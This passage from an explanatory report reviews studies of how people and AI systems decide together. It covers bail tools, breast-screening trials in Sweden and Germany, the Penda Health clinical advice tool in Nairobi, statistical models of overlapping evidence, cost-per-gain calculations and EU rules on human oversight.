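The best team scored 0.534, about 10% higher than the best alternative's 0.484, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The best alternative's score is slightly higher than the language model's 0.482, apparently because the researchers took the better alternative for each product before averaging.

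The "human-only" group, which scored 0.466, saw the formula's recommendation for every order, as did everyone else in the experiment. The 10% is therefore the gain from combining a language model with a person when both already have the formula. The comparison is useful to a company that uses such software, but it doesn't show how much better the team was than an unaided person. The formula could have made people's decisions worse at times. When some orders for one product never arrived, the formula kept counting them as on their way, so its recommendations were too low.

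An average gain can also arise without anyone benefiting from teamwork. If weak players copy the AI and strong players ignore it, the group's average can beat both baselines even though no player beats both their own solo score and the AI's. Baek and colleagues wanted to rule this out but couldn't, because no participant had handled the same product both with and without the language model.

Comparing the distributions of scores gives a minimum for the share of people who gain from working with the AI. Suppose 70% of people would score 0.5 or less if they were each given the higher of their own score and the AI's, but only 40% score 0.5 or less when they work with the AI. Then at least 30% of people must score above the higher of those two scores when they work with it. By this method, at least 60%, 30% and 36% of people gained on the three products.

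The two lower figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The estimate can't be negative, and with only about 20 people in each group, random variation alone could make it positive. The average individual gain was statistically significant for only one product. The score also leaves out the participants' time. A stronger model might make fewer of the mistakes that people corrected, such as overlooking lost orders.

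### When nobody learns the right answer

In the inventory experiment, actual demand eventually became known, but we can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, or how a rejected applicant would have performed if hired. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes are observed.

Scoring only the observed cases can be badly misleading. A tool that makes a judge stricter may lower the rate of offending among the people she releases, even if every extra detention is needless.

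Ben-Michael and colleagues get round this through the random assignment in their bail trial. The defendant doesn't know whether the judge has seen the tool's recommendation, so it can affect his behaviour only through her decision. Her choice was between cash bail and release without payment, so the unknown is what people given cash bail would have done if released without it. These invented figures show how the method works:

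| Per 1,000 hearings | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then offended | 150 | 130 |
| Released, did not offend | 600 | 590 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 280 |

With the tool, there are 20 fewer false negatives. False positives can't be counted directly, because nobody knows how many of the 250 or 280 people given cash bail would have been safe to release. But the assignment was random, so both groups should contain about the same number of safe people. If the judge released 10 fewer of them with the tool, she must have given cash bail to 10 more, which adds 10 false positives.

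Let c be the cost of a false positive, measured in false negatives. The tool changes the total cost by

10c − 20

so it helps if c is below 2. Ben-Michael and colleagues run a statistical test at each value of c. This shows for which values the judge does better with the tool, for which she does better without it, and for which the data can't settle the matter. People who disagree about how bad needless bail is can use the same analysis.

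The bounds on how well the tool would do alone depend on the cases where it disagrees with the judge, since when they agree they are both right or both wrong. In hearings where the judge did not see the tool's advice, 20.7% of defendants were people she released but the tool would have given cash bail, and the researchers could see what they did. Another 9.4% were people she gave cash bail but the tool would have released, so what they would have done if released is unknown. The researchers calculate a range for the tool's performance by considering everything from none of this second group offending to all of them offending. Hearings where the judge did see the recommendation help to narrow the range.

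They applied this to three outcomes, which were missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. The finding that advice left the judge's error rate unchanged gives both types of error equal weight. With that weighting, the tool alone was significantly worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, even allowing for the unknown outcomes. A large language model's decisions were also less accurate than the judge's.

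Because the tool is harsher than the judge, the case for automation gets weaker as needless bail is given more weight, and could get stronger for someone who thinks false negatives are much worse than false positives. Suppose a quarter of the people the judge released against the tool's advice went on to offend. Following the tool in those cases would avoid one false negative for every three false positives it added, which is worthwhile only if c, the weight of a false positive relative to a false negative, is below a third.

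The method scores each decision by what the defendant would have done if released without payment. It does not measure whether cash bail would have changed that, so giving cash bail to someone who would miss court either way counts as a correct decision, although it achieves nothing.

### Information people have not yet used

A trial can show how good the joint decisions are, but not how good they could have been. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure the room for improvement. They reason that any information people use should show up in their decisions. The value of information that people have not yet used is therefore

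best possible score using their decisions and the information − best possible score using their decisions alone

Suppose a doctor and an AI each assess 200 patients without seeing the other's opinion:

| Doctor's decision | AI's output | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 80 | 68 |
| Positive | Negative | 20 | 12 |
| Negative | Positive | 20 | 14 |
| Negative | Negative | 80 | 6 |

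Of the 200 patients, the doctor is right about 160 (80%) and the AI about 164 (82%). The best rule that uses both treats a patient as positive if either of them says so, and is right about 168 (84%). Combining them could therefore improve accuracy by up to four percentage points over the doctor alone and up to two over the AI alone.

A designer can use this measure to choose between models before testing them on people. Amin and colleagues similarly argue that, in an advisory tool, the combined value of the AI's and the person's information usually matters, rather than the value of the AI's alone. When Guo and colleagues compared five chest X-ray models with radiologists' reports, every model had information that the reports lacked, but the reports also included information missing from every model.

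The measure can also show how much of the AI's advice people fail to use. Guo and colleagues applied it to an earlier study in which over 5,000 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions captured about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided decisions captured about 15%. People who had seen the AI's predictions captured only about 30%, so they left more than half of the AI's value unused. Presenting the predictions better might therefore help more than improving the model.

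Guo and colleagues tested the measure by having 421 people guess the prices of 12 houses and then revise their guesses after seeing an AI's predictions. The experiment compared two almost equally accurate AIs, one of which used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them. By this measure, the AI with the disguised features could reduce the error by 4.6 percentage points and the other by 2.0.

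In practice, people's errors fell by 6.2 points with the AI that had the extra information and by 6.0 with the other. Both reductions are larger than the measure suggested, probably because it is calculated as if any systematic errors in people's guesses had already been corrected. More importantly, the gap between the AIs was far smaller than predicted. It widened when the display highlighted where the AI had information that people were missing, with errors falling by 6.9 and 5.3 points. The measure ranked the AIs correctly, but a designer shouldn't treat it as a forecast of how much people will improve. Calculating the measure also requires the right answers, so missing outcomes are a problem here too.

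### The size and cost of the gain

A human-AI team achieves complementarity if it makes fewer errors than the better party alone, whether it makes one fewer in 10,000 cases or half as many. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, criticise the concept for ignoring the size of the gain and what it takes to achieve it. They add that a poor team can qualify if the person and the AI are even worse alone, and that a good average can hide failures for particular groups. No team can qualify if the AI is perfect, even though following it would be completely reliable.

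They propose measuring the gain itself and then subtracting the cost of the collaboration:

gain = loss of the better party alone − loss of the team

net gain = gain − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest improvement an organisation would accept for each unit of cost. An organisation willing to spend at most an hour of human time per extra correct answer would accept Agarwal and colleagues' best policy, which takes 20 minutes, but not Jain and colleagues' system, which takes two hours.

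Ferrario and colleagues also want designers to report whether the gain lasts. They advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, and would instead treat it as one piece of evidence that a process is reliable, alongside proper validation, training and monitoring.

Their complaint about size applies more to the formal definition than to experimental practice, since Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analyses report effect sizes. Even so, a hospital couldn't work out from a g of −0.23 how many cancers it would miss. The net gain has a different flaw: it counts the team's time against it but ignores the time a person working alone takes. Suppose a person alone is 90% accurate and takes ten minutes per case, while the team is 91% accurate and takes four. The team is more accurate and faster, yet its net gain could be negative. The expected-cost formula avoids this by counting both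 errors and time for every option.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* proposes a stricter benchmark, the better of the person's and the AI's answers on each case. If each is right on 80 of 100 cases and at least one is right on 95, the usual benchmark is 80 and the stricter one is 95. The paper proves that a team that always picks one of the two answers cannot beat the stricter benchmark. A team estimating numbers can beat it by combining the two estimates. If a house is worth $200,000 and the estimates are $180,000 and $220,000, their average is more accurate than either.

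For decisions between fixed options, the stricter benchmark is more useful as an upper limit than as a pass mark. A team that gets 90 of the 100 cases right would fail it, but would still have gained 10 of the 15 points available from choosing perfectly between the two answers.

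## Results from breast screening and clinical advice

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram separately. An AI can improve the joint outcome by replacing one reading, marking suspicious areas, or flagging scans that look normal. Large studies in Sweden and Germany have measured the results in routine screening.

### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish trial, MASAI, used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each woman's mammograms. The AI gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or higher they also saw marks on suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. If one examination in ten scores 10, the AI group needs 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a cut of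 45%.

The trial recruited women at four sites in southwest Sweden, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading and followed them for about two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. Some of these are new, but others are cancers the radiologists missed.

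| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |

The last row follows from the first two, because sensitivity here counts interval cancers as missed.

The trial mainly tested whether AI made interval cancers much more common, and its protocol allowed an increase of up to 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval is just below the 20% limit, so the trial met its target, but the true effect could be anything from a substantial fall to a modest rise. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant.

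*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports MASAI's interim recall rates as 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. Since specificity was the same in both groups, most of the extra women recalled probably had cancer.

AI-supported reading found more cancers, recalled about as many healthy women and took less of the radiologists' time. On these figures, it is the better choice however a health service weighs missed cancers, needless recalls and reading time. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show complementarity. It also tested the triage and the marks together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

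### What overdiagnosis does to the figures

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman in her lifetime. The finding counts as a true positive when sensitivity is calculated, although she may have surgery or radiotherapy that doesn't benefit her. A designer who weighs only false negatives and false positives leaves this harm out.

In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The other 1.2 would either have been found at a later screening, in which case earlier treatment may help, or never have caused problems, in which case treatment can only harm.

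The interval cancer rate is a better guide than sensitivity, because finding harmless cancers doesn't lower it. If AI had found 1.4 extra harmless cancers per 1,000 women and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78%.

Some of the results are reassuring. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are a common source of concern about overdiagnosis. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer at a larger tumour stage (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues report these counts without testing whether chance could explain the differences.

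### PRAIM: an alert after a "normal" reading

The German study, PRAIM, kept two readers for every examination and changed the information shown to them. Eisemann and colleagues analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used AI-supported software.

Before anyone read the examinations, the software tagged those that looked clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious examinations. Radiologists first read these without help, and the software raised an alert only if they judged the examination normal. The alert showed the suspicious area, and radiologists could then change their decision or reject the alert.

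This order keeps the AI's suspicious findings from influencing the first reading, as in the earlier experiment where people searched before seeing the aid's marks. The "normal" tag can still influence that reading. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may even make use of readers' tendency to follow the AI, by making them less likely to recall healthy women.

The safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is fewer than two recalls without cancer for each cancer found, which seems acceptable. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were also correct.

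Overall, the AI group did better, but the figures depend heavily on a statistical adjustment:

| Per 1,000 women | AI, unadjusted | No AI, unadjusted | AI, adjusted | No AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group's detection rate was 17.6% higher, with a confidence interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. The difference in recall rates was not statistically significant.

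The adjustment was necessary because PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tag before they chose. Some read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because their usual software had better zoom. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, given the AI's tag and the radiologists involved.

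Easier examinations should have lowered the AI group's recall rate, yet its unadjusted rate was higher, so the radiologists who used AI most were probably those who recalled more women anyway. The results held up under several alternative analyses, but an unmeasured difference between the groups could still have affected them, which was not possible in MASAI. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

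Overdiagnosis is a bigger question in PRAIM than in MASAI. Of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive. Detection of invasive cancers rose by only 0.4 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. A designer who counted only invasive cancers would conclude that PRAIM had not established a benefit. Some of the DCIS would have become invasive, but only follow-up of interval cancers and later screening rounds can show how much.

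### Should anyone read the "normal" scans?

PRAIM didn't measure how much work the AI saved. Two radiologists read each examination in both groups, and the researchers could time readings only in the AI software. Radiologists using that software spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others.

The data do allow an estimate of the effects of automation. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. Reading the normal-tagged examinations caught these 20 cancers and caused 1,885 needless recalls, or about 94 for each cancer. Reading each examination twice, at 39 seconds per reading, would take about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours per cancer.

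If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless recall, the AI should decide the easier examinations alone. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that under this arrangement the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, while recalling 15% fewer women. They assumed that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they had before, but radiologists may read differently once they see only the harder ones.

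*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows the limits of testing an AI on its own. The study applied Google's mammography AI to 115,973 past examinations from British screening services and followed the women for 39 months. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers with a specificity of 94.3%, while the first human reader caught 43.7% with a specificity of 95.2%. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. But a simulation can't show how the remaining radiologists would respond to the AI. When the researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough from the past examinations that they had to reset the AI's thresholds.

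The Swedish and German results are also much better than those of Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, who used a set of cases with a high proportion of cancers and found that radiologists missed more cancers with AI than without it. That study also used a different AI and reading procedure. A reader study under artificial conditions can even show the wrong direction of effect.

### Members of the public using chatbots

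Language models give advice in a much less controlled way than a mammography system. The user decides what to ask and mention, and has to interpret the answer.

A randomised trial led by the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about medical symptoms. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients seeking* (2026) reports that the researchers drew up 10 medical scenarios with doctors. People who asked an AI made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet search.

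Comparing chatbot users with people who search the internet is sensible, because most people with a worrying symptom already have a search engine. It also sets a higher standard than a comparison with people who have no help. A model's score on medical exam questions would not show the result, because exam questions contain all the relevant facts, some of which a worried person's message may leave out.

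### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that gives advice without being asked. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested it in a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits. Most primary care in Kenya comes from clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The researchers randomly assigned these officers within each clinic, so that in total 57 had access to the tool and 49 did not.

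An earlier version gave feedback only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. The new version sent the patient's record to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finished a key part of it, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription. Penda first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back.

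The response was green, yellow or red. Green appeared as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appeared as a bell that the clinician could ignore. Red, for serious concerns, opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still made every decision.

Penda set the thresholds between the colours by writing instructions and examples for the model, then adjusted them after watching clinicians use the tool. Records without vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always triggered red. Gaps in the patient's history also did at first, but Penda relaxed that rule because it produced too many alerts, even though the alerts were reasonable. In effect, Penda set the threshold to improve the joint result of clinician and model, giving up some correct alerts so that clinicians would keep taking the rest seriously.

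Even so, clinicians initially did little with the alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, including in the control group, where the tool ran without showing its output. In the first weeks, the share was 35–40% in both groups. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

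Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated a sample of 5,666 visits from across the study:

| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | First month | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were statistically significant only in the second period. The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, so most of the improvement probably came from how Penda presented the advice and encouraged people to use it. Korom and colleagues can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of the technical fixes.

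In the later results, clinicians using the tool made one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, so avoiding one treatment error took very roughly 48 minutes of a clinician's time, though using the tool also prevented other kinds of error. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, since the share of visits in which their first attempt triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

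The physicians judged written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may reflect better note-taking. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only moderately more often than chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The study found no significant effect on patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour could also be a misleading measure of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely than other patients to seek care outside Penda, perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

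### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested almost the same tool in the same network. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

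Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no clear effect, and Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

They had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, but the earlier study suggests a much smaller effect. Its figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet treatment fails for only 2% of patients, so most errors don't lead to failure within two weeks. If failures fell by the same 13% as treatment errors, the drop would be less than 3 per 1,000 patients, compared with the 10 per 1,000 they had designed the trial to detect.

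The other results were similar to those of the first study. In 2,000 visits reviewed by a panel of Kenyan family doctors, clinicians with the tool were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost 4 cents. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which gives an unusually direct view of how clinicians responded to the advice:

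| | Share of red alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice was definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice was somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |

The panel judged clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be justified in only 28.4% of cases. The clinicians seem to have given the advice too little weight, as the radiologists did with CheXpert's predictions. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas in the earlier study Penda had actively pushed clinicians to resolve alerts.

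The comparison between groups may also have been weaker than it looks. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may have already used AI Consult and kept what they learned from it.

### What the designers tuned and what the studies measured

| | What the designers set | Main outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | The risk score at which a second radiologist reads the scan | Interval cancers |
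| PRAIM | The share of scans with a "normal" tag (about 60%) or a safety-net alert (1.5%) | Cancers found and women recalled |
| AI Consult, first study | How serious a problem must be to trigger each colour | Errors in patients' records |
| AI Consult, randomised trial | The same | Treatment failure within 14 days |

PRAIM's settings limit how often the AI gives input, and they aren't based on any stated view of how bad a missed cancer is. The safety net's results suggest its limit was cautious. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless recall would want to add alerts until the additional ones caused 20 needless recalls for each cancer they found. But the extra alerts would be less reliable and could cause alarm fatigue, so a designer would have to test a lower threshold first.

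Penda came closest to tuning for people's responses, but its measure, unresolved red alerts, is a form of adherence. These alerts were a reasonable proxy for treatment errors, which physicians found in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert and 34% of those that ended with a green one. For errors in the choice of tests, the figures were 29% and 31%, so getting clinicians to clear those alerts would probably have achieved little. Treatment failure is closer to what patients care about, but it is too rare to guide such adjustments in a network of this size. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths.

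## When joint optimisation fits and when it does not

Tuning a tool for the joint outcome takes more work than tuning it for standalone accuracy, because the designer has to study people as well as the model. The extra work makes sense if a person will make or share the decision, knows something the AI doesn't, and responds to advice in a fairly stable way that the designer can measure. The designer must also be able to score the outcome, and the improvement must be large enough to justify the extra work.

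### A person makes or shares the decision

If the AI's output takes effect with nobody involved, the joint outcome is just the AI's own performance, so the designer should choose the model that performs best alone. Training the AI to complement people makes that outcome worse. In Mahmood, Lu and Yin's image experiment, the AI trained this way was a better adviser than the standard AI, but alone it was right on 67% of images, compared with 73% for the standard AI.

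Joint optimisation does not help when a person is involved in name only. Suppose a benefits office requires a clerk to sign every decision, but the clerk has 20 seconds per file and approves whatever the software recommends. The most accurate model then also gives the best joint outcome, and training the model to complement a clerk who never disagrees with it would only add errors. The office could give the clerk time to read the files or stop requiring the signature.

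### The person knows something the AI does not

In Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan experiment, the AI had access to everything the specialists saw. With the best display, the specialists reached 74% accuracy, while the AI alone reached 82%. Better displays could narrow that gap, but the specialists had nothing to add that would make them more accurate than the AI.

People can improve a decision when they know a fact that the AI has missed. Campagner and colleagues call these "broken leg" cases, a term from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning should overrule it.

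Amin, Bennouna and colleagues work out how much a person's knowledge and an AI's have to differ. In their model, the two estimate a quantity, such as the right dose of a drug, and the loss is the squared error. Each averages pieces of evidence from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the AI uses 100 pieces of evidence and a physician knows 60 of them, λ is 0.6.

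The strength of evidence is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let τ0 be the precision of what everybody knows before looking at the case, τH the precision of the person's evidence and τA that of the AI's. The expected losses are

person alone: 1/(τ0 + τH)

AI alone: 1/(τ0 + τA)

person with AI, counting shared evidence twice: 1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA

The last line describes correlation neglect. Its first part is the loss if the two sets of evidence were independent, and its second part is the penalty for overlap.

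AI advice can't make a perfectly Bayesian person less accurate, because she recognises which of the AI's evidence she already has and uses only the rest. She is also more accurate than the AI alone as long as she has any evidence the AI lacks, because she combines it with all of the AI's evidence. A designer who cared only about accuracy would therefore never have a reason to remove her.

For the person who counts shared evidence twice, AI advice helps only if

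τA > (2λ − 1) × (τ0 + τH)

If less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with hers, the right-hand side is negative and even a weak AI helps. If more than half overlaps, a weak AI makes her worse, because it tells her little that is new and she gives extra weight to what she already knew. The AI alone does better than she does with its advice once

τA > [τH − 2λτ0 + √((τH − 2λτ0)² + 8λτH(τ0 + τH))] ÷ 4λ

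Complementarity is possible only if λ is below ½ + τH/(2(τ0 + τH)). The table shows results for τ0 = τH = 1, where this limit is 0.75.

| Overlap (λ) | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Never | τA below 2.56 | τA above 2.56 |
| 0.60 | τA below 0.40 | τA from 0.40 to 1.21 | τA above 1.21 |
| 0.85 | τA below 1 | Never | τA above 1 |

Automation eventually outperforms a person with AI advice because a stronger AI takes in more of the person's own evidence. With λ at 0.25 and τA at 2.56, the AI already has 64% of what the person knows, so she has little to add, and she counts most of what she knows twice. With λ at 0.60 and τA at 1.5, her expected loss is 0.433 with the AI's advice, while the AI's is 0.400. A perfect reasoner in her place would have an expected loss of 0.397, only slightly better than the AI's.

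Training people to allow for shared evidence, or designing displays that separate new evidence from old, would therefore keep advice useful for longer. Amin and colleagues also suggest training the AI to predict what people miss.

They argue that overlap depends mostly on the field of work. If each new model draws more evidence at random from the same sources, λ stays about the same while τA rises. But λ can change when the AI gains a new source. In the fact-checking study, participants could search the web but GPT-4o couldn't, so giving a newer model web search probably increases the overlap.

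Nobody has yet measured λ in a workplace, and the simplified model covers only one kind of mistake. The fact-checkers' evidence overlapped little with GPT-4o's, but they still did worse than the AI where it was confident, mainly because they overrated their own evidence.

Standalone accuracy can also understate how useful a human and an AI could be together. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If their evidence is independent, a flag from either one, taken alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease, while flags from both mean an 83.1% chance. If treatment is justified only above 50%, a flag from one is not enough to treat anyone, but treating the people flagged by both would reach about half of the cases.

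### The outcome can be observed and scored

Optimisation improves whatever the metric measures, so a poor metric can make a well-designed system worse. Bail decisions only partly meet the need for a good metric, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Colonoscopy is a less obvious case. Some AI systems analyse the video during the examination and mark possible polyps. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that trials consistently show doctors find more adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) with this help. But many of the extra growths they find are very small, and it isn't clear that removing them saves lives. The review also cites a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which can add cost and worry without preventing any cancer. A designer who tuned the system to maximise the number of polyps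 removed would count all of these removals as successes.

Some decisions have no right answer that anyone can observe, now or later. The chest X-ray researchers used the average opinion of five specialists as the truth. That is a reasonable substitute, but a system tuned to it learns to agree with specialists even where they are all wrong.

### The response can be measured and stays stable

The response function has to stay stable long enough to be useful. In Penda's clinics, clinicians with the tool left far fewer red alerts unresolved after Penda added coaching and made the tool faster. A designer who set the alert thresholds using data from the first weeks would have tuned them to behaviour that soon changed.

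A tool may never meet this condition if its supplier replaces the model every few months and the staff using it also change often. A Norwegian trial of AI in colonoscopy ran from November 2021 to June 2025 with one version of the software. A supplier might withdraw a language model before a trial that long had finished.

People's accuracy varies even without a new model. Participants in the fact-checking study who saw every AI assessment were 1.2 percentage points less accurate in September 2024 than a different group had been in July. That difference is at least three times the gain that Agarwal and colleagues project from adding people to GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. When the expected gain is this small, an old measurement may no longer show whether people help.

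If staff already see the AI's exact assessment on every case, and the right answers later become known, an organisation can use its own records to estimate how accurate people are when shown each assessment, without running an experiment.

### The gain repays the cost

In the fact-checking study, the best policy took about 20 seconds of human time per statement, averaged over all statements, and was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. An extra correct answer therefore took

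20 seconds ÷ 0.016 = about 1,250 seconds, or 21 minutes

With Sol and web search, the best policy sends 13.9% of statements to people. If a person spends 44 seconds on each of these, as in the experiment, the average across all statements is about 6 seconds. The projected gain is 0.3 to 0.4 points, so each extra correct answer would take roughly 25 to 35 minutes of human time. At $20 an hour, the price of an extra correct answer rises from $7 to between $8 and $12. The researchers do not report these prices, which are calculated from the study's figures.

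The comparison probably understates the rise, because it uses a measured gain for GPT-4o but a projected one for Sol. The same projection gives GPT-4o a gain of 2.3 points, or about 15 minutes per extra correct answer. On that basis, moving to Sol roughly doubles the time per extra correct answer.

An average also hides large differences between cases:

| AI assessment | People are right | AI alone is right | Human time per extra correct answer |
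|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 57% | 64% | 57% | 10 minutes |
| 69% | 69% | 69% | No gain |

The study's policy sends people every case on which they are even slightly more accurate than the AI, which makes sense only if their time costs nothing. An organisation willing to spend ten minutes per extra correct answer should send people only the cases near 50%, of which Sol leaves few, and automate the rest.

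Showing people the assessment also takes more time. It took 20 seconds per statement, compared with 16 when people were told only the average for the delegated statements, and accuracy was 0.2 percentage points higher. If that gain wasn't just chance, each additional correct answer took over half an hour of extra time.

The gains also have to justify the time spent on measurement. Participants in the first stage spent about 585 hours on their 45,030 judgements. Suppose an extra correct answer is worth an hour of human time. With GPT-4o, each one takes 21 minutes to obtain, which leaves a net benefit of 39 minutes. Recovering the 585 hours would therefore take about 900 extra correct answers, or 56,000 statements. With Sol, it would take roughly 250,000 to 450,000 statements. A smaller experiment would take less time, but a local newspaper that checks a few hundred claims a year would still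 do better to pick a sensible rule and skip the study.

Mistakes in other fields can be far worse than losing an hour. In Penda's first study, avoiding a treatment error took very roughly 48 minutes of a clinician's time, which many health services would gladly spend.

### Legal duties of human oversight

The law may prevent a designer from using automation even when it gives the best joint outcome. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. This right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Under the first two, people can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

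In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. If a designer gets staff to follow an advisory AI tool nearly all the time, the tool may therefore legally count as making automated decisions, even though a person has the final say.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU AI Act separately requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, which the law calls automation bias.

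This duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, Article 14 will apply from 2 August 2028.

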